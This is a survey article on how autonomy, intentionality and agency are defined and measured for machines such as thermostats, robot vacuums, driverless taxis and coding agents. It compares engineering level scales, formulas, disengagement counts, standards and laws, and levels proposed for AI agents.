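# Degrees of autonomy and intentionality in robots and software agents: definitions and measures

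## What do autonomy, intentionality and embodiment mean when said of a machine?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to serve some goal. Roughly speaking, an autonomous agent does this without a person steering it. Engineers apply the word "autonomous" to cars, space probes and computer programs, while philosophers apply it to people who live by principles of their own choosing, which is a much stricter standard. People use "wants" and "intends" just as loosely when talking about machines, sometimes as figures of speech and sometimes as serious claims about how a machine works.

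Four examples show where the terms autonomy, intentionality and embodiment are hard to apply to machines. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around a flat picking up dirt and returns to its charger when its battery runs low. A driverless taxi carries a passenger through city traffic to an address. A coding agent is a program that takes a request such as "fix the login bug", reads and edits a software project's files, runs the tests, and keeps working until they pass.

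Which machine is the most autonomous depends on what is measured. The thermostat needs a person to step in least often, since a household can ignore it for years. The taxi probably copes unaided with the widest variety of situations. The coding agent has a good case if the measure is how much of its own work a machine plans, even when its settings force it to ask before every command. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists the belief that autonomy has a single dimension as its first myth, and separates self-sufficiency (managing without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control).

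### Three senses of autonomy

Operational autonomy is how far a system does its task without a person directing, approving or correcting it. This is the usual engineering sense of autonomy. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes autonomous systems as able to act without the intervention of humans or other systems. An intervention here is a human act that corrects, stops or takes over from a running system. Operational autonomy depends on both capability, the most a system can do, and permission, what it may do without approval. A coding agent may be able to publish a finished program but still have to wait for someone to click "approve".

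Wooldridge adds that an autonomous system controls its own internal state and behaviour. He compares agents with the "objects" of ordinary programming, which are bundles of data and procedures. An object can control its state by keeping its data private, but it can't control when it acts, because any other part of the program can trigger the procedures its programmer has made public.

Self-determination, the second sense of autonomy, is the degree to which a system's own state and history, rather than its surroundings, determine its behaviour. A simple thermostat has high operational autonomy but very little self-determination, because its behaviour can be predicted from its setting and the room temperature, whatever happened yesterday. A vacuum cleaner with a map has more, because it can reach the same patch of carpet twice and clean it only the first time. Even a simple device can have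 high self-determination. For example, a wound-up music box plays the same tune whatever happens in the room.

Goal autonomy is how far a system sets or changes its own goals. The driverless taxi may select every turn and lane change, but the passenger chooses the destination. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the usual AI notion of autonomy oddly weak because it takes the agent's goal as fixed, whereas philosophers generally use the word for the capacity to give oneself the law. He reports that the predominant view in the literature on AI's long-term risks is that a machine could not rationally do that. An agent judges its options by its current final goal, and replacing that goal would normally make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent has reason to refuse. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. The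 main question is whether a rational agent must judge everything by its final goal, including the goal itself. People do seem to revise their deepest aims as they learn more about the world, and doing so isn't obviously irrational.

The table gives rough ratings, made by inspection and without any measurement.

| System | Operational autonomy | Self-determination | Goal autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
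| Thermostat | High: runs unattended | Very low: setting and temperature settle the output | None |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | High until it gets stuck | Moderate: its map and battery level matter | None: the owner sets the job |
| Driverless taxi | High where it has approval to drive | Moderate: its route and recent observations matter | Very low: the passenger names the destination |
| Coding agent | Depends on how often it must ask | Moderate to high: earlier steps shape later ones | Low: it picks sub-goals, the user picks the task |

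### Intentionality, intention and goal-directedness

In philosophy, a state has intentionality if it is about something, as a belief is about the weather. The term has no special connection with doing things on purpose. One sign of intentionality is that replacing a name with another name for the same thing can make a true statement about a belief false. *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), gives an example in which Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, so if Cronos fathered Zeus, he fathered Jupiter. But Janine may not believe that he fathered Jupiter, because she may never have heard the name Jupiter.

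An intention is the aim of an action, as distinct from its foreseen side effects. A human driver who brakes hard to avoid a cyclist may know that a passenger's coffee will spill, but she does not intend the spill. Wooldridge and Jennings divide mental states into information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, and pro-attitudes, which guide action and include desire, intention, obligation, commitment and choice. All of these states have intentionality, but only one is intention, so a report that a machine has "intentional states" may mean only that it has something like beliefs.

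Goal-directedness asks for less. It is how far behaviour is explained by reaching a goal, or how far a system spends effort on reaching one, and the various measures of it differ on which of those they mean. Wooldridge points out that programmers build goal-directed behaviour whenever they write a procedure: the procedure assumes certain starting conditions, and its goal is the result that should hold when it finishes. What he considers hard is balance. A system should pursue a goal long enough to reach it, yet drop the attempt when circumstances make the plan hopeless or the goal pointless. (He remarks that few human managers get this right.)

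The three can occur separately, even in ordinary devices. If someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat keeps the heating on for longer, which looks goal-directed, but hardly anyone would say the thermostat has an intention. A thermometer has no goal, yet its reading is in some sense about the temperature. Whether beliefs are about things in the same sense has long been disputed.

### What counts as an agent

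Most of the definitions that researchers still quote date from the 1990s, when "software agent" was a fashionable term. Two come from Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) calls an agent autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate its sensor data to its motor commands so that it attends to its goals successfully, and adaptive if it also improves with experience. *Artificial life meets entertainment* (Maes, 1995) describes autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act in it autonomously, and so realize the goals or tasks "for which they are designed". This second definition leaves out goal autonomy, since the designer supplies the goals.

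Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. On the weak notion an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy, in the sense of operating without direct intervention and having some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability, which means communicating with other agents and possibly with people;
- reactivity, or responding in good time to changes in its environment;
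- pro-activeness, which is taking the initiative towards a goal and not merely reacting.

Under the stronger notion, the system's builders also conceive of it or build it using concepts normally reserved for humans, such as knowledge, belief and obligation. This is close to philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

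Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, sought the broadest definition of an autonomous agent that would still exclude ordinary programs. They define it as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops. A spell checker that waits for a command does not qualify either, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might.

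A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It sits in a room, continuously senses the temperature and switches the heating, and then senses the warmth it has caused. Only the requirement that an agent pursue "its own agenda" might have excluded it, but Franklin and Graesser allow someone else to have designed that agenda. They accepted this result, placing thermostats at the low end of agency and humans at the high end, but conceded that a class this large is probably not useful without further requirements such as learning or planning. Wooldridge's textbook chapter likewise counts any control system as an agent, including thermostats, and reserves reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability for "intelligent" agents.

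Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin (2024), in *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents*, take three stricter conditions for agency from biology: the system defines its own individuality, it is the active source of activity in its environment, and it regulates that activity by norms. Like nearly every other machine, a thermostat does badly on the first condition, because its manufacturer decided its boundaries. The only norm by which it regulates its activity is a temperature that the householder chose.

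Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition, and they compare two companies' wording. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is operational autonomy and arguably applies to a thermostat. Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which leans towards self-determination and excludes a thermostat simply because it contains no language model.

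### Bodies, policies and language models

An embodied agent senses and acts through a physical body. The vacuum cleaner and the taxi are clear cases, and the thermostat is a minimal one. A disembodied agent, like the coding agent, runs on a physical computer but senses and acts directly only through software. Wooldridge's software counterpart to the thermostat is xbiff, a small program that checks a user's mailbox and changes an icon on the screen when there is unread mail. He judges its decision-making to be as simple as the thermostat's, with system commands in place of a temperature sensor and a heating switch.

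Some definitions exclude software. Franklin and Graesser quote one from 1991 that requires purposeful action "in the real world", and some theories of embodiment hold that nothing without a body could have goals of its own. But whether an agent has a body is not a reliable indication of how hard its surroundings are to deal with. Wooldridge gives both the everyday physical world and the Internet as places where an agent cannot get complete, accurate and up-to-date information.

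A policy describes what an agent does, whether or not the agent has a body. It is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps the agent's observations to its actions. A thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is fine. In the usual notation, π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*, and for the thermostat every such probability is 0 or 1. For an agent with memory, the whole history of observations and actions replaces *o*. A policy doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the behaviour, so a thermostat with a bimetallic strip and one with a microchip can have the same policy.

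A language model is a program that takes some text and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A language-model agent is such a model with tools attached, run repeatedly so that it can act towards a goal. In the coding agent, the model receives the request and writes a command, perhaps to open a file. A surrounding program carries out the command and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A model that answers one question and stops resembles Franklin and Graesser's payroll program. Inside this loop, however, the same model meets the two conditions that the payroll program failed, because it edits files that it will later read and it keeps running.

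### Criteria, scales and quantities

To measure any of this, a researcher needs an operational definition, which ties a term to a procedure other people can carry out. ("Operational" here does not refer to operational autonomy.) An example is "The taxi's autonomy is the average distance it drives between interventions." This definition is clear and repeatable, but it may not capture what we mean by autonomy, since a taxi that only circles an empty car park would score highly.

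Such procedures give different kinds of results. A yes-or-no criterion sorts cases into two groups, as Franklin and Graesser's definition does with agents and mere programs. An ordered scale ranks cases without measuring the distance between ranks. One example in Lassiter and Bent grades spatial tasks as micro, meso or macro, for work on a scale of centimetres, metres or kilometres. Levels of autonomy are usually ordered scales too. Level 4 is higher than level 2, but there is no basis for calling it twice as autonomous, and an average of levels has no clear meaning.

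With a true quantity, equal differences represent equal amounts and zero means none. The Celsius scale meets only the first condition, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Distance meets both, and navigation researchers base measures on it. Lassiter and Bent's measure averages a robot's scores over a series of attempts to reach a target. A failed attempt scores 0. A successful one scores ℓ/*p*, where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the distance the robot travelled, so the shortest route scores 1 and a detour scores less. If a vacuum cleaner makes three trips to its charger, travelling 5 metres where 4 would do (0.8), then 12 where 6 would do (0.5), and never arriving on the third (0), its overall score is about 0.43. The average does not distinguish a robot that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary from one that takes the shortest route half the time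 and otherwise fails, since both score 0.5.

Other numbers only look like quantities, such as the Tool Dexterity Index that Lassiter and Bent also describe for software agents. It awards +1 for the best use of a tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool and −1 for misuse, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. The order of the three outcomes is sensible, but the sizes of the penalties are a choice. Over ten opportunities, an agent that makes the best choice six times and ignores a better tool four times scores 0.4, and so does one that makes the best choice seven times and misuses a tool three times. If the milder penalty were −0.25, the same behaviour would put the first agent ahead by 0.5 to 0.4.

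## How do engineers and lawmakers grade a machine's independence from people?

Most attempts to grade autonomy measure operational autonomy, which is how little a person has to do while the machine works. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers on how people and robots interact. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those used the operational sense.

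Engineers and lawmakers usually grade a machine's independence on a scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Scales differ in whether they track the person's role in making the decision, watching the machine, standing by in case of failure, or choosing where the machine may work.

### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known ladder while studying how an operator could search for objects under water, and pick them up, from a distance. According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or not, and the ladder was a reply to that. Later writers mostly use a wording from 2000, which runs roughly as follows:

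1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

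A coding agent that waits for a click before each command is at level 5. The step to level 6 is larger than it looks, because a level 6 system goes ahead when the person doesn't respond, while a level 5 system keeps waiting. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterward. The ladder therefore tracks the choice of options in its lower part, then the authority to act, then reporting. A system could in principle be high on one of these and low on another.

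A single level of automation doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each of which can have its own degree of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A smoke alarm gathers and interprets information without help but leaves the fire to someone else, while a sprinkler system also puts water on it. The paper recommends choosing a degree for each function because automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace them. Designers should therefore consider how each choice affects the operator's workload, attention and skills, as well as the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

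Here is the robot vacuum cleaner on the four functions, again rated by inspection.

| Function | The vacuum's part | The owner's part | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads its bump, drop and distance sensors | None while it runs | Very high |
| Analysing it | Builds a map and estimates its own position | Names the rooms, corrects the map | High |
| Deciding | Picks the route and when to recharge | Picks the rooms, the times and the no-go areas | High for the route, low for the job |
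| Acting | Drives, sweeps, docks | Frees it from cables, carries it upstairs | High until it gets stuck |

The third row is hard to grade with a single level because "deciding" covers both which way to turn at the sofa and whether to clean the bedroom, and the vacuum makes only the first of these decisions. Splitting the job into four functions helps, but someone still has to choose how finely to divide each one. The ten levels also fit the deciding row much better than the others, since it is unclear what a veto over a bump sensor would be.

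Some experimental evidence suggests that more automation does not always improve performance. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had people do a simulated control task at different levels of automation. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options together than when either did it alone, so a middle level can be worse than the levels on either side of it. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and made people more aware of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. Kaber later argued that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in a reply, and wanted research to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The levels can still describe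 who does what, but a machine's level should not be read as a forecast of how well the machine and its operator will work together.

### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes J3016, the classification behind phrases such as "a level 4 car". It has six levels, from 0 to 5, and in the 2021 edition three tests determine the level.

The first test is who drives, meaning who steers, controls speed, watches the road and responds to what happens on it. The second is who takes over when something fails or the car meets a situation it can't handle. The third is under what conditions the system works, for example only on motorways, only in one city, or only in dry weather. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain.

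| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Takes over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

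The person stops being the driver between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the car may steer itself for an hour, but the person must watch throughout. At level 3 she may look away, as long as she can take over when the car alerts her. At level 4 she may sleep, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system works. A shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace and a taxi that covers a large city may both be level 4.

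Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what the feature is designed to do, not on test results. A prototype designed as a level 4 taxi is level 4 even if the safety driver takes the wheel every mile. That is sensible for classifying designs, but the level doesn't show how well a design works.

J3016 also advises against the word "autonomous" and recommends "driving automation" instead. One reason is that "autonomous" means self-governing in law and philosophy, while even the most advanced driving system only carries out instructions from its makers and users.

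### Adding the difficulty of the job

The driving levels barely reflect how hard the driving is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework for unmanned vehicles of all kinds that has three axes: independence from people, complexity of the mission and difficulty of the environment. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) quotes a 2007 paper on ALFUS, according to which autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity".

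These axes resolve the puzzle of the thermostat, which scores very high on independence but close to zero on mission and environment. The robot vacuum scores nearly as high on independence, but its mission is slightly harder and it works among chair legs and socks. The taxi scores high on all three. However, evaluators must now grade missions and environments too, and it isn't obvious how to compare heavy rain with a crowded pavement.

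Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, regard charts of levels as easy to understand but largely subjective, and propose a formula. A washing machine, a Roomba vacuum and a Waymo taxi can all be quite independent, they note, yet people are more inclined to call the last two autonomous. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the task, and set

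α = *I* (1 − e^(−*C*/λ)),

where α is autonomy, *I* is independence on a scale from 0 to 1, *C* is the complexity of the task and λ is a benchmark complexity. If either *I* or *C* is zero, so is autonomy. Full autonomy would take infinite complexity, so no machine reaches it.

In a hypothetical example, a washing machine, a vacuum and a taxi each have an independence of 0.9. If the washing machine's task has a tenth of the benchmark complexity, its autonomy is about 0.09. The vacuum, whose task is exactly at the benchmark, gets 0.57, and the taxi, at four times the benchmark, gets 0.88. If engineers then get used to harder tasks and double the benchmark, λ, the same vacuum in the same flat falls to 0.35. Beernaert and colleagues accept this, and expect the autonomy of an unchanged system with an unchanged task to decay over time. This matches how people talk, since few would now call a washing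 machine autonomous, but it makes the number depend partly on current expectations. Another problem is that they define *C* as the number of possible ways of carrying out the task. They concede that this leaves out uncertainty, which is most of what makes city driving hard.

Uncertainty is central to Antsaklis (2019), in *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*. He defines autonomy relative to two lists, one of goals and one of things that may vary or go wrong. A system counts as autonomous if it can reach every goal on the first list, without outside help, whatever the second list throws at it. A train on fixed rails at an airport and a car in a city both carry people from one place to another. The car needs more autonomy because other cars change lanes without warning and pedestrians step into the road. Antsaklis writes the level of autonomy as a product,

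*L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> × *M*<sub>U</sub>,

where *M*<sub>G</sub> measures the goals and *M*<sub>U</sub> the uncertainties. He then assumes that the interventions a system needs are inversely proportional to the uncertainties it can handle, which gives a second version, *L* = *M*<sub>G</sub> / *M*<sub>I</sub>, with *M*<sub>I</sub> measuring the interventions. His example is a thermostat. A simple one keeps a home comfortable and saves energy only if the residents change the setting when they go out or go to bed. A smart one with occupancy sensors reaches the same goal with fewer adjustments, so its level is higher.

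In an appendix Antsaklis applies this to the six driving levels. He holds the goals fixed at 10 and tries two ways of assigning the interventions.

| Driving level | *L*, first calibration | *L*, second calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

Both calibrations keep the levels in order and agree at the two ends, but a level 4 car has four-fifths of the autonomy of a level 5 car on the first and one-twentieth on the second. Antsaklis notes that the values change but doesn't discuss it further. Nothing in the driving levels favours either calibration, so the formula adds precise-looking distances to a scale that has only an order. The formula works better for comparing two systems with the same goals when one can handle everything the other can and more, but that comparison doesn't require numbers.

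### Scales for robots

*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) keeps a scale of levels but bases it on whether a person, a robot or both do the sensing, planning and acting. Its ten levels run from manual operation through remote control and several kinds of shared control to full autonomy. At the level called executive control, a person gives the robot a general goal and the robot does all three. A robot vacuum belongs at about this level when its owner taps "kitchen". Beer, Fisk and Rogers suggest starting from a particular task and asking which parts of it the robot should do, and to what extent, so one robot can have several levels.

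Kim and colleagues argue that human and robot involvement can vary independently, whereas this ladder and ALFUS both assume that the two add up to 100 per cent, so that more of one means less of the other. A swarm of drones may need a busy operator and still do a lot of goal-directed work itself, while a robot that wanders at random needs no operator and does hardly any. They therefore plot human disinvolvement and the robot's goal-oriented involvement on separate axes.

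They call the second of these "intentional autonomy". The name is unfortunate, because it has nothing to do with intentionality in the philosopher's sense. It requires that the robot aims at a goal and has some internal representation of it, which makes it a form of goal-directedness. Their full list has six forms of autonomy:

- operational, the degree to which no human operator is involved while the robot runs;
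- intentional, the degree of the robot's own goal-oriented involvement;
- shared, where both are involved, either at the same time or by turns;
- non-deterministic, the degree to which nobody specified the behaviour beforehand;
- cognitive, covering reasoning, decisions and moral judgement;
- physical, covering movement and energy supply.

Under this scheme, a robot vacuum that cleans each room alone still shares autonomy by turns if its owner carries it from room to room.

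The taxonomy doesn't provide a way to measure autonomy. Kim and colleagues say it's unclear how anyone would measure non-deterministic autonomy, and the ideas they mention, such as counting the "if" statements in a program, are rough. The taxonomy is useful for preventing false disagreements. One study they cite reports that people trust a robot more when it has more autonomy, and another reports that they trust it less. The first appears to have varied how often a person intervened and the second how capable the robot's thinking was, so both results may well be right.

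### Counting what people do

A level describes how a machine is designed. An obvious way to measure how it performs is to count the times someone has to step in. For cars, the usual figure is distance per intervention, which is easy to inflate by driving in undemanding conditions, as in the example of the taxi in an empty car park.

California produced the largest public set of such figures. Its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how far they had driven and how often they had "disengaged" the system. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over at once. In the reports for 2019, Waymo recorded 110 disengagements in about 1.45 million miles, or roughly one every 13,000 miles. The Chinese company Baidu had a better rate, with six in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000.

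Few observers concluded that Baidu had the better car. Six disengagements are too few to support a ranking. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, six in that distance are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. The companies also drove on different roads, and each decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will tend to report more disengagements than a reckless one with the same software. The reporting requirement covered only testing, so the figures left out rides that companies with commercial permits gave to customers. In 2025 the department proposed replacing these reports with more specific ones on vehicles that halt in the road and failures that affect the driving task.

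Disengagements in the old sense cannot happen when nobody is in the driving seat. The comparable event is when the car sends a request to a remote helper or stops and waits for a technician.

Another approach adjusts for how eventful the surroundings are. Pittman summarises a 2021 measure by Meakin that takes the number of changes in the environment, subtracts the number of times a supervisor stepped in, and divides the result by the number of changes. A taxi that meets 1,000 changes and needs help with ten would score 0.99. This deals with the empty car park, where there are few changes to get credit for, but it doesn't settle what counts as one change. A pedestrian who hesitates at a kerb, steps out and steps back could count as one change or three.

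Researchers who work with teams of robots often use neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable standard. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) combined it with the time an operator spends on the robot at each visit to estimate how many robots one person can run. If a vacuum cleaner works for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of untangling, one person could in theory look after 30 of them. As a measure of autonomy, neglect time ranks a thermostat above much more sophisticated robots because a thermostat rarely needs attention. It also depends on the standard the user sets, and it undercounts supervision because time an operator spends watching a robot without intervening counts as neglect.

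All these counts require some access to the people running the machine. Pittman wants a measure for an observer who has none, such as someone who sees an unfamiliar drone and needs to know whether it has a pilot. The method records the machine's actions as a sequence, such as "left turn, straight, right turn", and compares it with a stored sequence of human actions using the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A larger distance indicates higher autonomy. Scores below 2 correspond to level 1 on the driving scale, and scores from 5 to 5.9 to level 5.

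Pittman presents this as a theoretical proposal without trial data and notes that it needs good sensors, is vulnerable to deliberate deception, and covers only actions for which there is a human recording. A more basic problem is that acting unlike people is poor evidence of independence from them. Companies generally want a driverless taxi to drive like a careful human, and a taxi that did so perfectly would score 0. A remote-controlled car might score fairly high if its operator drove erratically.

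### What standards and laws count as autonomous

Legal and standards definitions have to give an answer for a given machine, so we can test them on an awkward case. Suppose a driverless taxi reaches roadworks and can't tell whether a lane is open. It stops and sends pictures to an employee in an office, who replies that the left lane is clear. The taxi then drives on by itself. Under the standard J3016, this is remote assistance, and the taxi remains at level 4, provided it can reach a safe stop without the employee. If she steered it from her desk, that would be remote driving and she would be a driver.

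The 2021 edition of ISO 8373, the international vocabulary for robotics, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The standard treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and a machine needs only some of it to count as a robot. The taxi meets the definition of autonomy for most of its journey, except for the minute at the roadworks.

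ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary standard for artificial intelligence, defines autonomy far more strictly. It requires goal autonomy, meaning that a system can change its goals or its intended domain without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that performs its whole mission unaided but can't change the mission reaches only "full automation", one level below. Under this definition the taxi is not autonomous, with or without its helper, and neither is any car on sale. Two standards from the same parent organisation therefore give opposite answers.

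Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. A recital explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines treat this as a low threshold that excludes systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. A program that needs a person to type in its inputs still meets the threshold if it produces the output itself. The taxi easily meets it too, though its detailed obligations come mostly through the EU's vehicle approval rules. An ordinary thermostat is probably autonomous enough as well, but it falls outside the definition because it follows a rule that people wrote and infers nothing.

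Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if equipment in the vehicle, and not an individual, is controlling it, and if no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A vehicle can therefore count as autonomous while an employee responds to queries from the vehicle, but not while an employee continuously watches its video, ready to brake, even if she never does.

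The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

| Definition | Helper answers the taxi's questions | Helper watches live, ready to brake |
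|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Level 4, without the word "autonomous" | Level 2 if the design relies on her, level 4 if not |
| ISO 8373 | Autonomous except while it waits for an answer | Autonomous until she brakes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| EU AI Act | Autonomous enough to be an AI system | Autonomous enough to be an AI system |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
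| Directive 3000.09, by analogy | Autonomous in what it does without asking | Autonomous |

The two definitions differ because they serve different purposes, and neither is a finding about what autonomy really is. British legislators wanted to know when a person may stop paying attention, so they don't count a machine as autonomous while someone is monitoring it. The Pentagon wanted extra review for weapons that could choose targets themselves, and it counts a weapon as autonomous even if someone can override it, since that person might be too slow or too trusting to do so.

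### The case against ladders

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, reviewed military robotics in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It concluded that the Pentagon should stop debating levels of autonomy, which had been of little help in designing systems. It also argued that no system is fully autonomous, because people always direct and supervise it at some point, as they do with soldiers. It proposed that designers instead work out which decisions go to the person and which to the machine, at each stage of a mission and for each rank in the chain of command.

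That report prompted Bradshaw and colleagues to list seven myths about autonomy. The first, that autonomy has one dimension, applies directly to ladders. One taxi may be able to drive at night but have permission only for daytime, while another may have permission for more than it can safely do. A ladder that puts both at the same level hides the first taxi's unused ability and the second's danger. The second myth is that autonomy has clearly separated levels at all. Two others are that reaching the top of a ladder removes the need for people to work with the machine, and that the top is always desirable. The experiment by Endsley and Kaber gives some support to this criticism of ladders, since the way person and computer divided the work mattered more there than how much of it the computer did.

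Sorting machines into levels is still useful because legal decisions need a clear line, though this doesn't justify everything claimed for them. A court has to decide whether the person behind the wheel was driving. Under the UK Act, someone in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives while the feature is on, unlike someone in an ordinary car. A police officer can't act on an autonomy score of 0.57. Insurers, licensing offices and weapons review boards also need a line they can apply to a particular machine on a particular day.

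The driving levels are useful to regulators mainly because the middle ones mark changes in a person's duties, from watching the road, to being available to take over, to neither. Only some of the Sheridan and Verplank levels mark such changes, and scores on ALFUS or from a formula don't mark them at all. The UK Act uses no levels. Officials authorise a particular vehicle to drive itself in particular places and circumstances, and a person must drive it everywhere else.

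## How are levels of autonomy defined for software agents?

The levels of driving automation cover one job, and people broadly agree on what it involves. A software agent may do tasks as different as fixing a bug and booking a flight, so anyone defining levels of autonomy for such agents must first choose what to grade. Lassiter and Bent sort recent scales by whether they grade how much of the work the agent does, the agent's role, or the user's role. A scale could also grade who holds control, including whether the agent can recognize when to hand it back.

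### Four ladders

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE driving levels to tasks in general. Its scale, from A.0 to A.5, measures how much a system does without its principal, the person or group directing it. An A.0 system acts only as the principal dictates. An A.1 system does a single task by itself, and an A.2 system does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 system does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions. An A.4 system does all tasks in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system does all tasks without oversight.

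The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 is rated A.2, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools A.3, and a Waymo car A.4. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is also rated A.3. It chose every move itself, but people had to start and end the games and deal with technical faults. If the only task were choosing moves, AlphaGo would belong near the top of the scale, so the rating depends heavily on which tasks the rater includes.

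*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines six levels of autonomy by the role the AI plays. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do a wide range of mental work as well as people can. Level 0 involves no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives feedback or does sub-tasks, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent.

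In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **L1, operator:** the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent edit a plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
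- **L3, consultant:** the agent plans and does most of the work, while the user comments and requests changes but may have no way to take over.
- **L4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when a consequential action needs approval.
- **L5, observer:** the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

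The difference between L3 and L4 is fairly small. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Some of the role names are also easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues, who use "consultant" for the AI rather than the user. Other frameworks have still adopted the five roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses them to help decide how strictly an organisation should govern an agent.

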